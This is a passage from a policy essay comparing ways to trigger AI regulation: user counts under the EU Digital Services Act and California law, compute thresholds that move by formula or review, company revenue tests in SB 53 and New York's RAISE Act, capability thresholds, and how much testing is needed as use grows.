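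Even if the Commission could designate a model for its reach alone, some of the resulting duties would fit poorly. Röttger and colleagues examined a draft of the Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. They found that protecting models against theft and deliberately trying to provoke misbehaviour mainly address advanced capabilities. The required risk reports could include tests for bias. But according to Hacker and colleagues, the final code singles out the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and only the last has much to do with a large audience.

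The Digital Services Act, as published by the Council of the European Union in 2022, requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU at least every six months. Each figure is an average over the past six months, and the European Commission can demand an up-to-date number between publications. Once the average reaches 45 million, the Commission designates the service for heavier duties, which begin four months after it notifies the company.

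If a company doesn't publish or supply its numbers, the Commission can still designate it using any other information it has, after giving the company ten working days to respond.

The duties suit the harms that Röttger and colleagues describe. A designated service must assess its effects on areas including elections, public debate, fundamental rights and children. It must then act on the risks it finds and pay for an outside audit every year. It must also assess risks before it introduces any feature likely to have a critical effect on them.

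A service takes much longer to lose its designation than to gain it. The Commission ends a designation only after the service has stayed below 45 million users for an uninterrupted year, and the duties continue for four months after the Commission notifies the company. A service that loses most of its users therefore remains under the full duties for at least 16 months. This is expensive for a company in decline, but it prevents a service from avoiding an audit because its use fell for a single month.

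In November 2025, the European Commission concluded in its report *on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* that the threshold of 45 million users was well calibrated. The Commission was assessing a law it enforces itself, and its main evidence was the wide range of services the threshold had caught. It added that an AI service can have the same duties if it legally qualifies as an online platform or search engine and has enough users. Because the Act counts the users of a service, replacing the model behind a chatbot would not restart the count, whereas it could under a rule that counts users separately for each model.

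California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, came closest to a pure user-count law for AI. It covered anyone who produced a generative AI system with more than 1 million monthly visitors or users, if the public could access the system in California. The law didn't say that the million had to be Californians, or specify a period for averaging the count. An earlier draft on LegiScan's *CA SB942* page used an average over the preceding 12 months. Without an averaging period, a service with 1.1 million users in August and 900,000 in September would apparently have been covered only in August.

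The law was due to start in January 2026, but the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed it to 2 August. From then on, covered companies had to provide a free tool that could recognise images, video and audio from their own systems, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. They also had to put a hidden label in this content and offer users a visible one. Each day of violation could cost a company $5,000.

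The user threshold lasted 59 days. SB 1000 removed it on 30 September 2026, taking effect as soon as the governor signed it, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). The law now applies to generative AI systems of any size that the public can access in California, with some exceptions. SB 1000 also reduced the burden on small companies by letting them rely on another company's tool to check the labels.

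The change shows a limit of the case for counting users. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), describes fake nude images of 16 pupils that circulated at a California middle school in 2024. One person with an obscure app can do that, and a label on the image is equally useful whether the app has 1,000 users or 10 million. Where each output can do serious harm by itself, a user threshold mostly exempts small tools. Removing the threshold also means that nobody has to forecast or count users to know whether the duty applies.

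California's rules still set a user threshold for large platforms that distribute other people's content. From January 2027, platforms with more than 2 million unique monthly users during the preceding 12 months must look for information on whether a file is AI-made and show that information to their users. Audience size plausibly matters more here, because fakes spread on these platforms.

### The delay before a count takes effect

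The main objection to counting users is still that the count comes only after release, and the averaging rule determines how long after. Suppose the invented company's assistant gains 1 million EU users every month, and a law imposes duties at 5 million.

With monthly reports, as Röttger and colleagues propose, the regulator learns at the start of month six that the assistant has crossed the threshold. A six-month average first passes 5 million in month eight, at 5.5 million. If the company publishes its average only in months six and twelve, the first published figure above the threshold comes in month twelve, at 9.5 million. If the duties begin four months later, as under the Digital Services Act, they start in month 16, when the assistant has 16 million users. The regulator could bring that date forward by four months by demanding a new figure in month eight.

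In return, averaging can keep a brief spike in use from triggering the duties. If the assistant normally had 3 million users and a viral video raised that to 8 million for one month, a monthly count would trigger the duties, but the six-month average would be only 3.8 million.

The delay occurs in practice. Shein, an online retailer, opened its EU marketplace to other sellers in June 2023 and reported 108 million monthly users in February 2024, more than twice the threshold. According to the European Commission, designation followed two months later, so the heavier duties would have begun around August 2024, some 14 months after the marketplace opened. Tens of millions of people were using the marketplace before the duties applied. The Commission presents this timeline as proof that the process is fast, which it is by the standards of legislation.

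Supporters of counting can reply that these harms build up gradually. If a slanted chatbot shifts opinion a little with every conversation, a duty that begins in month six still prevents most of the harm that would have occurred over the following years. Protection against theft has to start much earlier, but Röttger and colleagues want a user count used alongside other criteria, including compute.

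Their two thresholds also give the regulator some warning. If hosts start reporting at 5,000 users and the heavier duties begin at 5 million, a model whose audience doubles every month takes about ten months to go from the first to the second. During that time, the regulator can watch it grow and find evaluators. A very fast launch would leave almost no warning.

The reply is weaker for harms tied to a date. A model that slants its political answers in the weeks before an election can affect the result, and a duty imposed later won't reverse it. Hacker and colleagues themselves treat possible irreversible harm as one of the marks of systemic risk. Lawmakers might therefore want a few inexpensive duties, such as a basic test for political bias, to apply at release regardless of audience size.

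Still, if duties that arrive late were ruled out, many widely used models would probably face no duty at all. The invented company's model, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, would never cross the EU's compute threshold, however popular it became. The European Commission would have to designate the model individually under Annex XIII, and to do that on grounds of reach, the Commission would need to know how many people were using it.

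## The case for thresholds that move by formula or review

A fixed threshold becomes outdated as models grow, and users can be counted only after release. Supporters of a moving threshold propose a compromise in which lawmakers announce in advance how the number will change, and later events determine its value. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to create a process for this that also lets them change what is measured if a new number isn't enough. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also recommends that any compute threshold come with a mechanism for updating it.

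### What a moving threshold should keep constant

A regulator has to know what it wants to keep constant before it can move a threshold sensibly. Erben and colleagues describe two possible goals and ask the EU to clarify which one it has. One is to examine whichever models are the most advanced at the time, to learn what is coming. The other is to cover every model above a certain level of ability.

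Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what it is meant to cover. To cover only the largest models, the regulator must raise it as fast as training compute grows, which has been four- to fivefold a year. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would then become 4 to 5 × 10^26 after one year. To cover a constant level of ability, the regulator must lower the threshold as algorithms improve. If those improvements continue to have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, the threshold would fall to about 4 × 10^25 in the same year. The two results differ by a factor of 10 to 13.

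Erben and colleagues want the threshold to cover the most advanced models. They think it works best when it selects the top 10 to 20, partly because a regulator can examine only a limited number. They also expect society to learn to defend itself against models of a given ability, sometimes with help from other AI models. When an ability spreads to cheaper models, they want regulators to rely on other tools and lower the threshold only as a last resort, since a lower threshold would also cover many old models.

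The drawback of a top-20 threshold is that a model doesn't become safer when 20 larger ones appear. Hacker and colleagues describe this as the moving target problem. If society hasn't adapted by the time a model drops out of the top 20, the regulator has exempted it too early.

Erben and colleagues also recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They expect the current figure to cover too many models, including some from previous generations that they consider unlikely to pose systemic risks. Test results could support or undermine that judgement. Erben and colleagues would raise the threshold further if the models above it consistently proved low-risk.

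At the growth rate they report, though, about as many models would exceed 10^26 a year and a half later as exceeded 10^25 when they made the recommendation. So their case for moving the threshold regularly is stronger than their case for any particular number.

### Three ways to move it

The simplest design in the study is a formula that sets the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold would rise automatically as the largest known run grew.

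The difficulty is that one company's announcement can change other companies' duties. Suppose the invented company is training a successor model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and is preparing for the heavier duties. A rival then reveals a run of 10^27 FLOP. The threshold rises to 10^26, so the heavier duties no longer apply to the invented company. If the rival later corrects its figure to 6 × 10^26, the threshold falls to 6 × 10^25 and the duties return, even though the invented company has changed nothing.

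Erben and colleagues worry about this uncertainty and about leading companies choosing what to disclose to influence the threshold. They also note that developers rarely publish their training compute, so the largest known run may not be the largest. They suggest basing the formula instead on the growth trend across the most advanced models, because a single announcement would hardly affect that trend.

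A formula based on compute doesn't adjust for better algorithms, which they consider the most serious problem, and neither version solves it. If a new training method let small models match large ones, the formula would still raise the threshold whenever someone trained a larger model.

A scheduled review can take such evidence into account. Erben and colleagues propose that the enforcement authority review the threshold twice a year with advice from technical experts. The authority would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and how much more efficient algorithms have become.

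But developers would know the review dates. A company whose model is about to cross the threshold might postpone the last part of training until after a review it expects to raise the threshold. It could also publish or withhold information about its models just before the review. If an important breakthrough came a week after a review, the regulator would normally not respond for almost six months.

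The third design gives the task to a permanent expert body, such as a scientific panel or a dedicated office, which can change the threshold whenever the evidence requires it. Its staff would learn over time how companies use compute and could stay in contact with regulators abroad. But the body would need many experts, and clear procedures to keep its decisions open to scrutiny. Developers would have less certainty than under scheduled reviews, because a change could bring them under the duties unexpectedly. Erben and colleagues add that a company might reveal an ability it doesn't intend to release, hoping to provoke a change that hurts its competitors.

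The study's advice on which design to adopt isn't entirely consistent. Its summary recommends reviews twice a year, whereas its chapter on thresholds leans towards the permanent body and argues that faster responses probably outweigh the added uncertainty. The two positions are closer than they look, since the summary also recommends that experts monitor developments between reviews and be able to call an extra one, and the chapter mentions a minimum period between changes as a possible safeguard. A permanent staff that normally changes the threshold only on fixed dates, with an emergency procedure for breakthroughs, would fit both.

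### Choosing a number for the next six months

A regulator that reviews its threshold every six months needs to set one that will still work at the next review. Training compute doubles in six months if it grows fourfold a year, and increases by a factor of about 2.2 if it grows fivefold. Erben and colleagues conclude that such a regulator should plan for roughly a doubling.

A hypothetical regulator can examine ten models thoroughly. In January, the market has 32 large models, and the regulator expects each developer to replace its model by July with one trained with twice the compute. The table gives training compute in 10^26 FLOP.

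| Number of models | January | July, growth stalls | July, compute doubles | July, compute doubles twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 14 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| **Models above a threshold of 3** | **5** | **5** | **10** | **18** |

A threshold of 1.5 × 10^26 would cover the ten largest models in January. The regulator expects compute to double by July, so it sets the threshold at 3 × 10^26. If the forecast is right, the threshold will cover exactly ten models in July.

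If growth stalls, the regulator misses the five models at 2 × 10^26, which is half the group it wanted to examine. If compute doubles twice, the threshold covers eight more models than intended. The regulator then needs almost twice the staff, or has to give each model little more than half the planned attention. Eight additional developers also have to meet duties the regulator meant for others.

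Even a correct forecast leaves a gap at the beginning, because only five models exceed the new threshold on the day it takes effect. The regulator could narrow this gap by starting at 1.5 × 10^26 and announcing an increase of about 12 percent a month, which would double the threshold over six months. The threshold would then rise by formula between reviews, and a review would correct the formula.

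Growth in training compute could stall. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists the cost of training, the limited supply of chips, the difficulty of running so many processors in parallel, and environmental effects as obstacles. It cites a 2018 estimate that the trend could last until between 2022 and 2028. When researchers repeated the analysis in 2022 with more data, they arrived at 2030 to 2040. With frequent reviews, the regulator doesn't have to decide which estimate is right, because an error in either direction lasts only until the next review.

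### When it pays to tie a duty to an index

Economists have studied a similar problem in pollution control, where regulators also have to choose a number before they know how conditions will develop. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) describes the ideal solution as a "contingency message", a complete schedule of what a company should do in every possible situation. Regulators can't realistically write one, because it would be expensive to draw up and hard to understand, and only the company knows some of the necessary facts. Conditions would also change before the regulator finished the schedule, so it would need another.

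Weitzman therefore asks which simple instruction, a fixed price or a fixed quantity, does less damage until the regulator revises it. For pollution, the price would be a tax per tonne and the quantity a limit on tonnes. The price works better when the benefit of each further unit changes more slowly than its cost. The quantity works better in the opposite case, where too little of something quickly becomes dangerous.

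Newell and Pizer (2008), in *Indexed Regulation*, add a third simple instruction, a quantity that rises and falls in proportion to an index, which is something the regulator can measure. When the United States phased lead out of petrol, for example, it limited the grams of lead per gallon, so the total lead allowed depended on how much petrol refiners produced. The proportional complaints duty works the same way, with the number of monthly users as the index and the number of investigators as the quantity.

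An index helps if it moves together with the amount that would have turned out best. It does harm if it moves for unrelated reasons, or if it moves so much that the rule overreacts. Newell and Pizer combine these effects in one condition. Let X be the variability of the index and Q the variability of the best amount, each measured as its standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) divided by that average. Let ρ be the correlation between them, which is 1 if they always move together in a straight-line relationship and 0 if there is no such relationship. The indexed quantity is better than the fixed one if

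X ÷ (ρ × Q) < about 2

The 2 comes from a short calculation. Assume that the harm from an error grows with its square, so that being off by two investigators is four times as bad as being off by one. The average squared error is Q² under a fixed rule and Q² + X² − 2ρXQ under a proportional rule. The proportional rule therefore has the smaller error when X is less than 2ρQ. When the ratio of X to ρQ is 1, the proportional rule adjusts by the right amount on average. When the ratio is 2, it adjusts by twice the right amount, and its average squared error is the same as the fixed rule's.

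Newell and Pizer applied the condition to national limits on carbon dioxide that would rise and fall with the size of the economy. In a simplified calculation, the ratio ranged from 0.9 for South Korea to 4.0 for Japan, before allowing for how deeply each country intended to cut its emissions. They concluded that indexing would improve the limits in some countries and worsen them in others.

The invented company plans on ten investigators for 1 million users. Suppose the best number of investigators typically differs from the plan by 10 percent, or one person, and the number of users by 15 percent. If the correlation between the two differences is 0.9, the ratio is 0.15 ÷ (0.9 × 0.10), or about 1.7, and tying staff to user numbers is worthwhile because it reduces the typical error from 1 investigator to about 0.7. If the correlation is only 0.5, perhaps because most complaints come from a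 few unreliable features rather than general growth, the ratio is 3. The typical error rises to about 1.3 because the company keeps hiring and dismissing people in response to changes in user numbers that have little to do with complaints.

The original example assumed that exactly one user in a thousand complains each month, so complaints follow user numbers perfectly, the ratio is 1, and indexing removes the error. But if a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon takes the same work for 100,000 users as for 10 million, tying it to user numbers only adds noise.

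A rule can also consist of a fixed base plus a smaller amount that varies with the index. In the case with a correlation of 0.5, the best such rule would require about 6.7 investigators plus one for every 300,000 users. It would still require ten at 1 million users, but the typical error would fall to about 0.9, slightly less than under the fixed rule. Newell and Pizer show that a well-chosen rule of this kind never does worse than a fixed quantity, but they say that regulators rarely, if ever, use one. To choose the base, a regulator must already know how closely the index and the best amount are related, and it probably won't know this for a new AI service.

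The theory fits AI only approximately. Newell and Pizer mainly consider cases where the best amount varies by less than about 10 percent, while a forecast of AI users can be wrong by a factor of ten. Their exact formula favours indexing more as uncertainty increases, but they don't intend the underlying model for such large swings. Their model also deals with uncertainty about the cost of reducing pollution, while the complaints duty mainly involves uncertainty about how much work is needed, although the arithmetic of overreacting and underreacting is the same in both cases.

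They also point out that the index must be known in time to affect the company's decision. The number of monthly users is a workable index for the duty to hire investigators, because a company can hire them as its audience grows, but not for protection against theft.

The same condition supports Erben and colleagues' advice to use the growth trend instead of the single largest training run. A regulator that wants to examine the top ten models cares about the size of the tenth largest. One company's exceptional project can multiply the size of the largest run without affecting the tenth, so the largest run is a highly variable index, and its correlation with the size of the tenth is doubtful.

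Scheduled reviews replace a mechanical index with the judgement of the people who conduct them. Pizer and Prest (2016), in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, studied climate rules that governments revise periodically. They estimated that emissions limits with permits that companies can save or borrow between periods would be worth $2 billion more over five years than a price on emissions. That advantage could disappear if the revisions partly reflected political "noise" that doesn't serve the public interest. For AI thresholds, this suggests that frequent reviews are worth having only if evidence influences the result more than lobbying does.

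### Who has the power to change the number

The EU AI Act's recitals call 10^25 an "initial threshold" that should change over time. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts amending the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The article sets no formula or date for these changes, and the Commission itself judges when one is necessary.

The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change, and the Commission could use them to justify moving the threshold in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper, so more models cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the regulator can examine only a limited number.

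The Commission's power also has limits. Under the AI Act's *Article 97*, it lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects at least three months before the period ends. *Article 97* also gives Parliament and the Council three months to block each change, and either can extend this period by another three months.

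The extra time makes forecasting harder. If the Commission adopted a new threshold in January and Parliament extended the objection period, the threshold could not apply until July. With two reviews a year, it would then stay in force until the following January, when training compute would have grown four- to fivefold since the threshold was chosen. So even with reviews every six months, the Commission would have to forecast a year ahead, unless Parliament and the Council agreed to let changes through quickly.

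A formula could avoid this delay if the Commission had to adopt it only once. But Article 51(3) refers to amending thresholds, and it isn't clear whether that covers replacing a number with a formula. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) revised many other parts of the Act but left Article 51 unchanged.

The Digital Services Act sets a threshold of 45 million users, about 10 percent of the EU's population, and adjusts it by formula. If the population rises or falls by at least 5 percent from its 2020 level, the Commission must reset the threshold to 10 percent of the new population, rounded to a whole million. The EU had about 447 million inhabitants in 2020, so growth to 470 million would raise the threshold to 47 million.

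This formula is highly predictable because population changes slowly and official statistics record it. For the same reason, it does little to correct a wrong forecast of how much people will use online services. If every platform doubled its audience, many more would come under the heavier duties, and the threshold would not change. The formula fixes the share of the population that a service must reach. That makes sense if the law is meant to supervise services that can influence a large part of society, but it would not help a regulator that wants to supervise a fixed number of companies.

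California's SB 53 does not adjust its thresholds automatically. The Department of Technology reviews them each year but can only recommend changes, which the Legislature must pass a bill to adopt. Unlike the European Commission, the Legislature can change what a threshold measures as well as its value. It can also act quickly, as it did with the user threshold in the AI Transparency Act.

### Predictability for developers

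The main argument against a moving threshold is that a developer may not know its duties when it designs a model. Designing and training a model can take nine months, and with reviews twice a year, at least one review is likely to fall within that time. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, describes the EU's figure as an early test of whether the rules can keep up with the market while remaining legally predictable. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to updating the figure.

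Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish a non-binding projected range for the next threshold, based on the growth of training compute, and that they avoid surprising companies with changes in the middle of development, except in extraordinary circumstances. In the imagined market, a regulator with a threshold of 3 × 10^26 in January could announce that the July figure will probably be between 6 and 7 × 10^26. A company planning a model of 4 × 10^26 for the autumn would then know that it probably won't be covered, and one planning 10^27 that it probably will. Only companies planning models near the projected range would remain in doubt, and many of them would be unsure under a fixed threshold too, because their own compute estimates have a margin of error.

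An unexpected reduction in the threshold can also disrupt companies more than an unexpected increase. If the regulator raises the threshold, some companies will have spent money preparing for duties that no longer apply, but their models won't be delayed. If it lowers the threshold, a company may suddenly need evaluators and stronger security for a model that is almost finished. A lawmaker could therefore let the threshold rise at any review but require longer notice before lowering it, or could apply to each model the threshold in force when the developer committed its chips. Either rule would let some models escape a reduction, so the regulator would still need the power to designate a dangerous model individually.

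With these precautions, a threshold that usually rises seems predictable enough for developers. The greater risk is to the public, because each increase exempts models that people may still be using, and a regulator under pressure from industry may find it easier to raise a threshold than to lower it. If the regulator published test results for the models it was about to exempt, the public could at least see whether the increase was justified.

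Updating a threshold also doesn't help if it measures the wrong quantity. Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would put the invented company's model even further from the heavier duties, however many users it had. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that compute thresholds would fail altogether if companies kept reusing the same base models and improved them with methods that need little extra compute. They say they see no sign of this yet, but that is hard to reconcile with their acknowledgment that the link between compute and ability has weakened.

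## The case for triggers based on company size or tested capability

Some critics think better forecasts of compute or user numbers would solve little, because neither measures how dangerous a model is. They would base duties on the developer's size or on what the model can do in tests.

### Hooker's criticism of compute

Sara Hooker, who then led a research group at the AI company Cohere, made an early statement of this view in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She pointed out that lawmakers had never justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over some other figure. She also argued that small models were catching up with large ones because of better data and improvements developers made after the main training run. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

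That comparison is weakened by its reliance on parameter counts, because training compute also depends on the amount of training data. By the usual rule of thumb, which multiplies the two, the 8-billion-parameter model would need as much training compute as the larger one if it were trained on 22 times as many tokens. Cohere also had a commercial interest in the argument, which it repeated to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). One of its models was among the small ones that Hooker listed as outperforming a much larger model.

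Even so, events soon supported Hooker. Two months after the essay, OpenAI released o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), o1-mini could outperform many of the most advanced models in mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds another problem, distillation, in which a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one and get similar abilities with far less compute.

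Hooker's concern that the thresholds would cover almost no models has held up less well. In mid-2024, no model in public use met the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 81 models will exceed it by the end of 2028, and that 165 will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25. Hooker's proposal allowed for such growth by tying the threshold to a percentile of the models released each year. It would also use an index of several performance measures instead of compute alone.

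Still, o1-mini came from OpenAI, which was also training some of the world's most advanced models. A rule that applied to the whole company would have covered o1-mini, whatever its training compute.

### Regulating the developer as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose what they call entity-based regulation. The law would apply to a company because of its own characteristics, such as how much it spends on AI research. The duties would cover its work in general as well as its individual models.

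Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is closer to banking than to pharmaceuticals, because a widely used system needs constant monitoring and its safety depends on how the company runs it. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it stays much the same after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks because a bank's mistake can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

Some dangers don't come from any one model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of the paper's examples, a developer has a highly capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has such information. A threshold applied to each model separately could miss the combination.

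A company-based rule also avoids some awkward definitions. A law that requires a report on every new model has to define when a repeatedly modified model counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on major new abilities it has found in any of its systems, and report major decisions in between.

Their sample wording covers a company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or "plans to spend" that much in the current one. The second test still relies on a forecast, but the forecast is the company's own budget, which it largely controls and a regulator can later compare with the accounts. They expect the spending threshold to need updating less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

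A developer might try to stay below the $1 billion threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

The more serious objection is that small companies may build dangerous models. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size for this reason, citing DeepSeek. They also warn that such measures could cover huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A test of AI spending mostly avoids this second problem, but it would still miss a small firm that found a cheap way to build a powerful model. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that if dangerous abilities spread that widely, they have no very good answer for the models behind the frontier.

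### Revenue tests in California and New York

California's SB 53 applies its company-size test only to developers that meet the law's compute definition. Such a developer counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Because affiliates count, a developer can't avoid this classification by splitting itself into affiliated companies.

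Lawmakers originally set the figure at $100 million to avoid overburdening start-ups, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They raised it to $500 million to address opposition to the bill, according to a later Assembly analysis.

The revenue test determines how much a frontier developer must do. A smaller frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only a large one must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments for the public, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

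New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The amended law, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adopts California's two steps, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the switch from compute spending to revenue changes which companies the law covers.

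The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so revenues in 2026 will determine which companies count as large on that date. Its penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so it sets no fine for smaller ones that ignore their duties in New York.

Suppose the invented company trains a new model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, releases it on 1 January and charges each user $20 a month. With the planned 1 million users, it earns $240 million a year and never counts as large. With 10 million users, it earns $200 million a month and passes $500 million in mid-March. But both states use revenue from the preceding calendar year, so the heavier duties begin only the next January, nine and a half months later. The table assumes that the company had little revenue before the release, spent $150 million on compute for frontier models, and spends $400 million a year on AI research.

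| Test | Quantity | First year, 10 million users | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | More than $1 billion of AI research spending, last year or planned for this year | Not covered | Not covered |
| RAISE Act, original | At least one frontier model and more than $100 million of compute spending in total | Covered | Covered |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, amended | A model above 10^26 FLOP and more than $500 million of revenue last year | Lighter duties only | All duties |

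The delay gives the company most of a year to prepare. It needs that time in New York, where a large frontier developer may not operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The public is worse off, because 10 million people use the model for a year before the company has to publish a risk framework. If the number of users then falls to 100,000, the full duties continue until the end of the second year, even though revenue has fallen to $2 million a month.

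A revenue threshold also misses companies that grow on investors' money rather than sales. A start-up could raise $2 billion, train an extremely capable model and give it away while earning almost no revenue. New York's original test would have covered that company. California's legislature anticipated part of the problem when it wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed.

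New York's law does help in one way when forecasts are wrong, because large frontier developers share the cost of running the office that enforces it. The office therefore depends less on a budget that lawmakers fixed in advance.

### Triggers based on what a model can do

Company size is a weak indicator of whether a particular model is dangerous. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose making further safeguards depend mainly on capability thresholds, levels of ability that a developer should not pass without extra protection. One such threshold might be based on how much a model can help someone obtain a biological weapon.

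Ideally, triggers would be based on risk itself, as in other industries. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. Estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for such a rule, so Koessler and colleagues would use them to help choose capability thresholds. At most, the estimates would also be one consideration among several when a company decides whether to go ahead. To set these thresholds, a company or regulator would decide how much risk is acceptable, work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and identify the level of ability at which the risk becomes too high.

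This calculation can depend on the number of users. Koessler and colleagues list the number of malicious people using a model as a factor in risk. Suppose the acceptable chance of a serious attack is 1 percent a year, and 10 of the invented company's 1 million users want to carry one out. If the model gives each of them a 0.05 percent chance of success, the total risk is about 0.5 percent. With 10 million users and 100 would-be attackers, the same model creates a risk of about 5 percent, which is above the acceptable level. The number of users matters less if determined attackers would seek out the model anyway, but a capability threshold can still depend on a forecast of use.

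Capability tests also need to be scheduled. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. New York also allows a different schedule, but only if the enforcement office agrees.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 points on some test, the company tests it every three months, and its score normally rises by 5 points a month. The company has to add safeguards at 45 points, since the score could reach 60 before the next test. That 15-point margin relies on a forecast that progress will continue at the same rate. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, a model that scored 44, and so didn't need safeguards, could reach 74 before the next test.

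Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look. Experts also disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and the abilities may appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. Bommasani and colleagues are also unsure which tests are trustworthy enough, but they see an advantage over compute in that outsiders may be able to repeat a test and check the result.

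So far, California and New York leave capability thresholds to the companies. A large frontier developer must define its own thresholds in its framework and follow them, but it can revise the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The advocacy group ARI argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises over the past two years. ARI has a stake in this claim because it is campaigning for a federal law, but a threshold is weak if a company can move it when its model gets close. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a capability-based definition that changes over time.

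### The reply from defenders of compute thresholds

A revenue test spares small firms more reliably than a compute threshold, whose protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. Defenders of compute thresholds say the thresholds spare small firms, and CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* also notes this advantage.

The better argument for compute thresholds is that regulators can use compute to decide which models to test first. Revenue can identify a company but not which of its models to examine, and a capability test can't identify the models that need testing unless someone has already tested them all. When GPT-4 was the standard of comparison, Transformer argued that new dangers would probably appear first in the models with the most training compute. Models like o1-mini have made that less certain, but compute remains one of the few clues available before anyone has run a test.

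The two camps also overlap. Koessler co-wrote both the paper arguing for capability thresholds and an earlier one defending compute thresholds. In the earlier paper, Heim and Koessler call the debate over which is better "misguided", because they want compute used only as a first filter. Such a filter answers much of Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection, because a company must test any model that crosses the compute threshold, whether or not it wants to know the result.

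The company-size triggers in California and New York don't help with capable models that use little compute. Even a large developer's risk framework has to cover only its models above 10^26 operations. New York's original act also covered distilled models, but the final version leaves them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A company with billions in revenue could therefore release another model like o1-mini without including it in the framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a compromise that would close this gap. A developer that trained one model above 10^26 FLOP would come under the law, and its duties would cover all its risky activities, including work on smaller models.

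## How the testing and monitoring needed grow with use

Supporters of counting actual use generally assume that a model with ten times as many users needs more testing and monitoring. Some of that work grows tenfold and some doesn't grow at all, depending mainly on whether a regulator wants to limit the share of uses that go wrong or the total number that do.

### What a clean test record proves

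Suppose the invented company tests its assistant 30,000 times before release and sees no serious failure. An assistant that had one serious failure per 100,000 uses would still pass all 30,000 tests about three times in four.

Statisticians have a shortcut, the rule of three, for working out how high the failure rate could still be. If the model fails in a share p of uses, the chance that a single test shows no failure is 1 − p. The chance that n independent tests all show none is (1 − p)^n. A clean record becomes implausible when this chance falls to 5 percent:

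(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the company would have had less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures in n trials. It can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most 3/n.

After 30,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 uses. If people use the assistant 1 million times a day, as the company expected, there could be up to 100 failures a day. At 10 million uses a day, there could be up to 1,000. To bring that back down to 100, the company would need 300,000 clean tests. If use had reached only 100,000 a day, 3,000 clean tests would have been enough.

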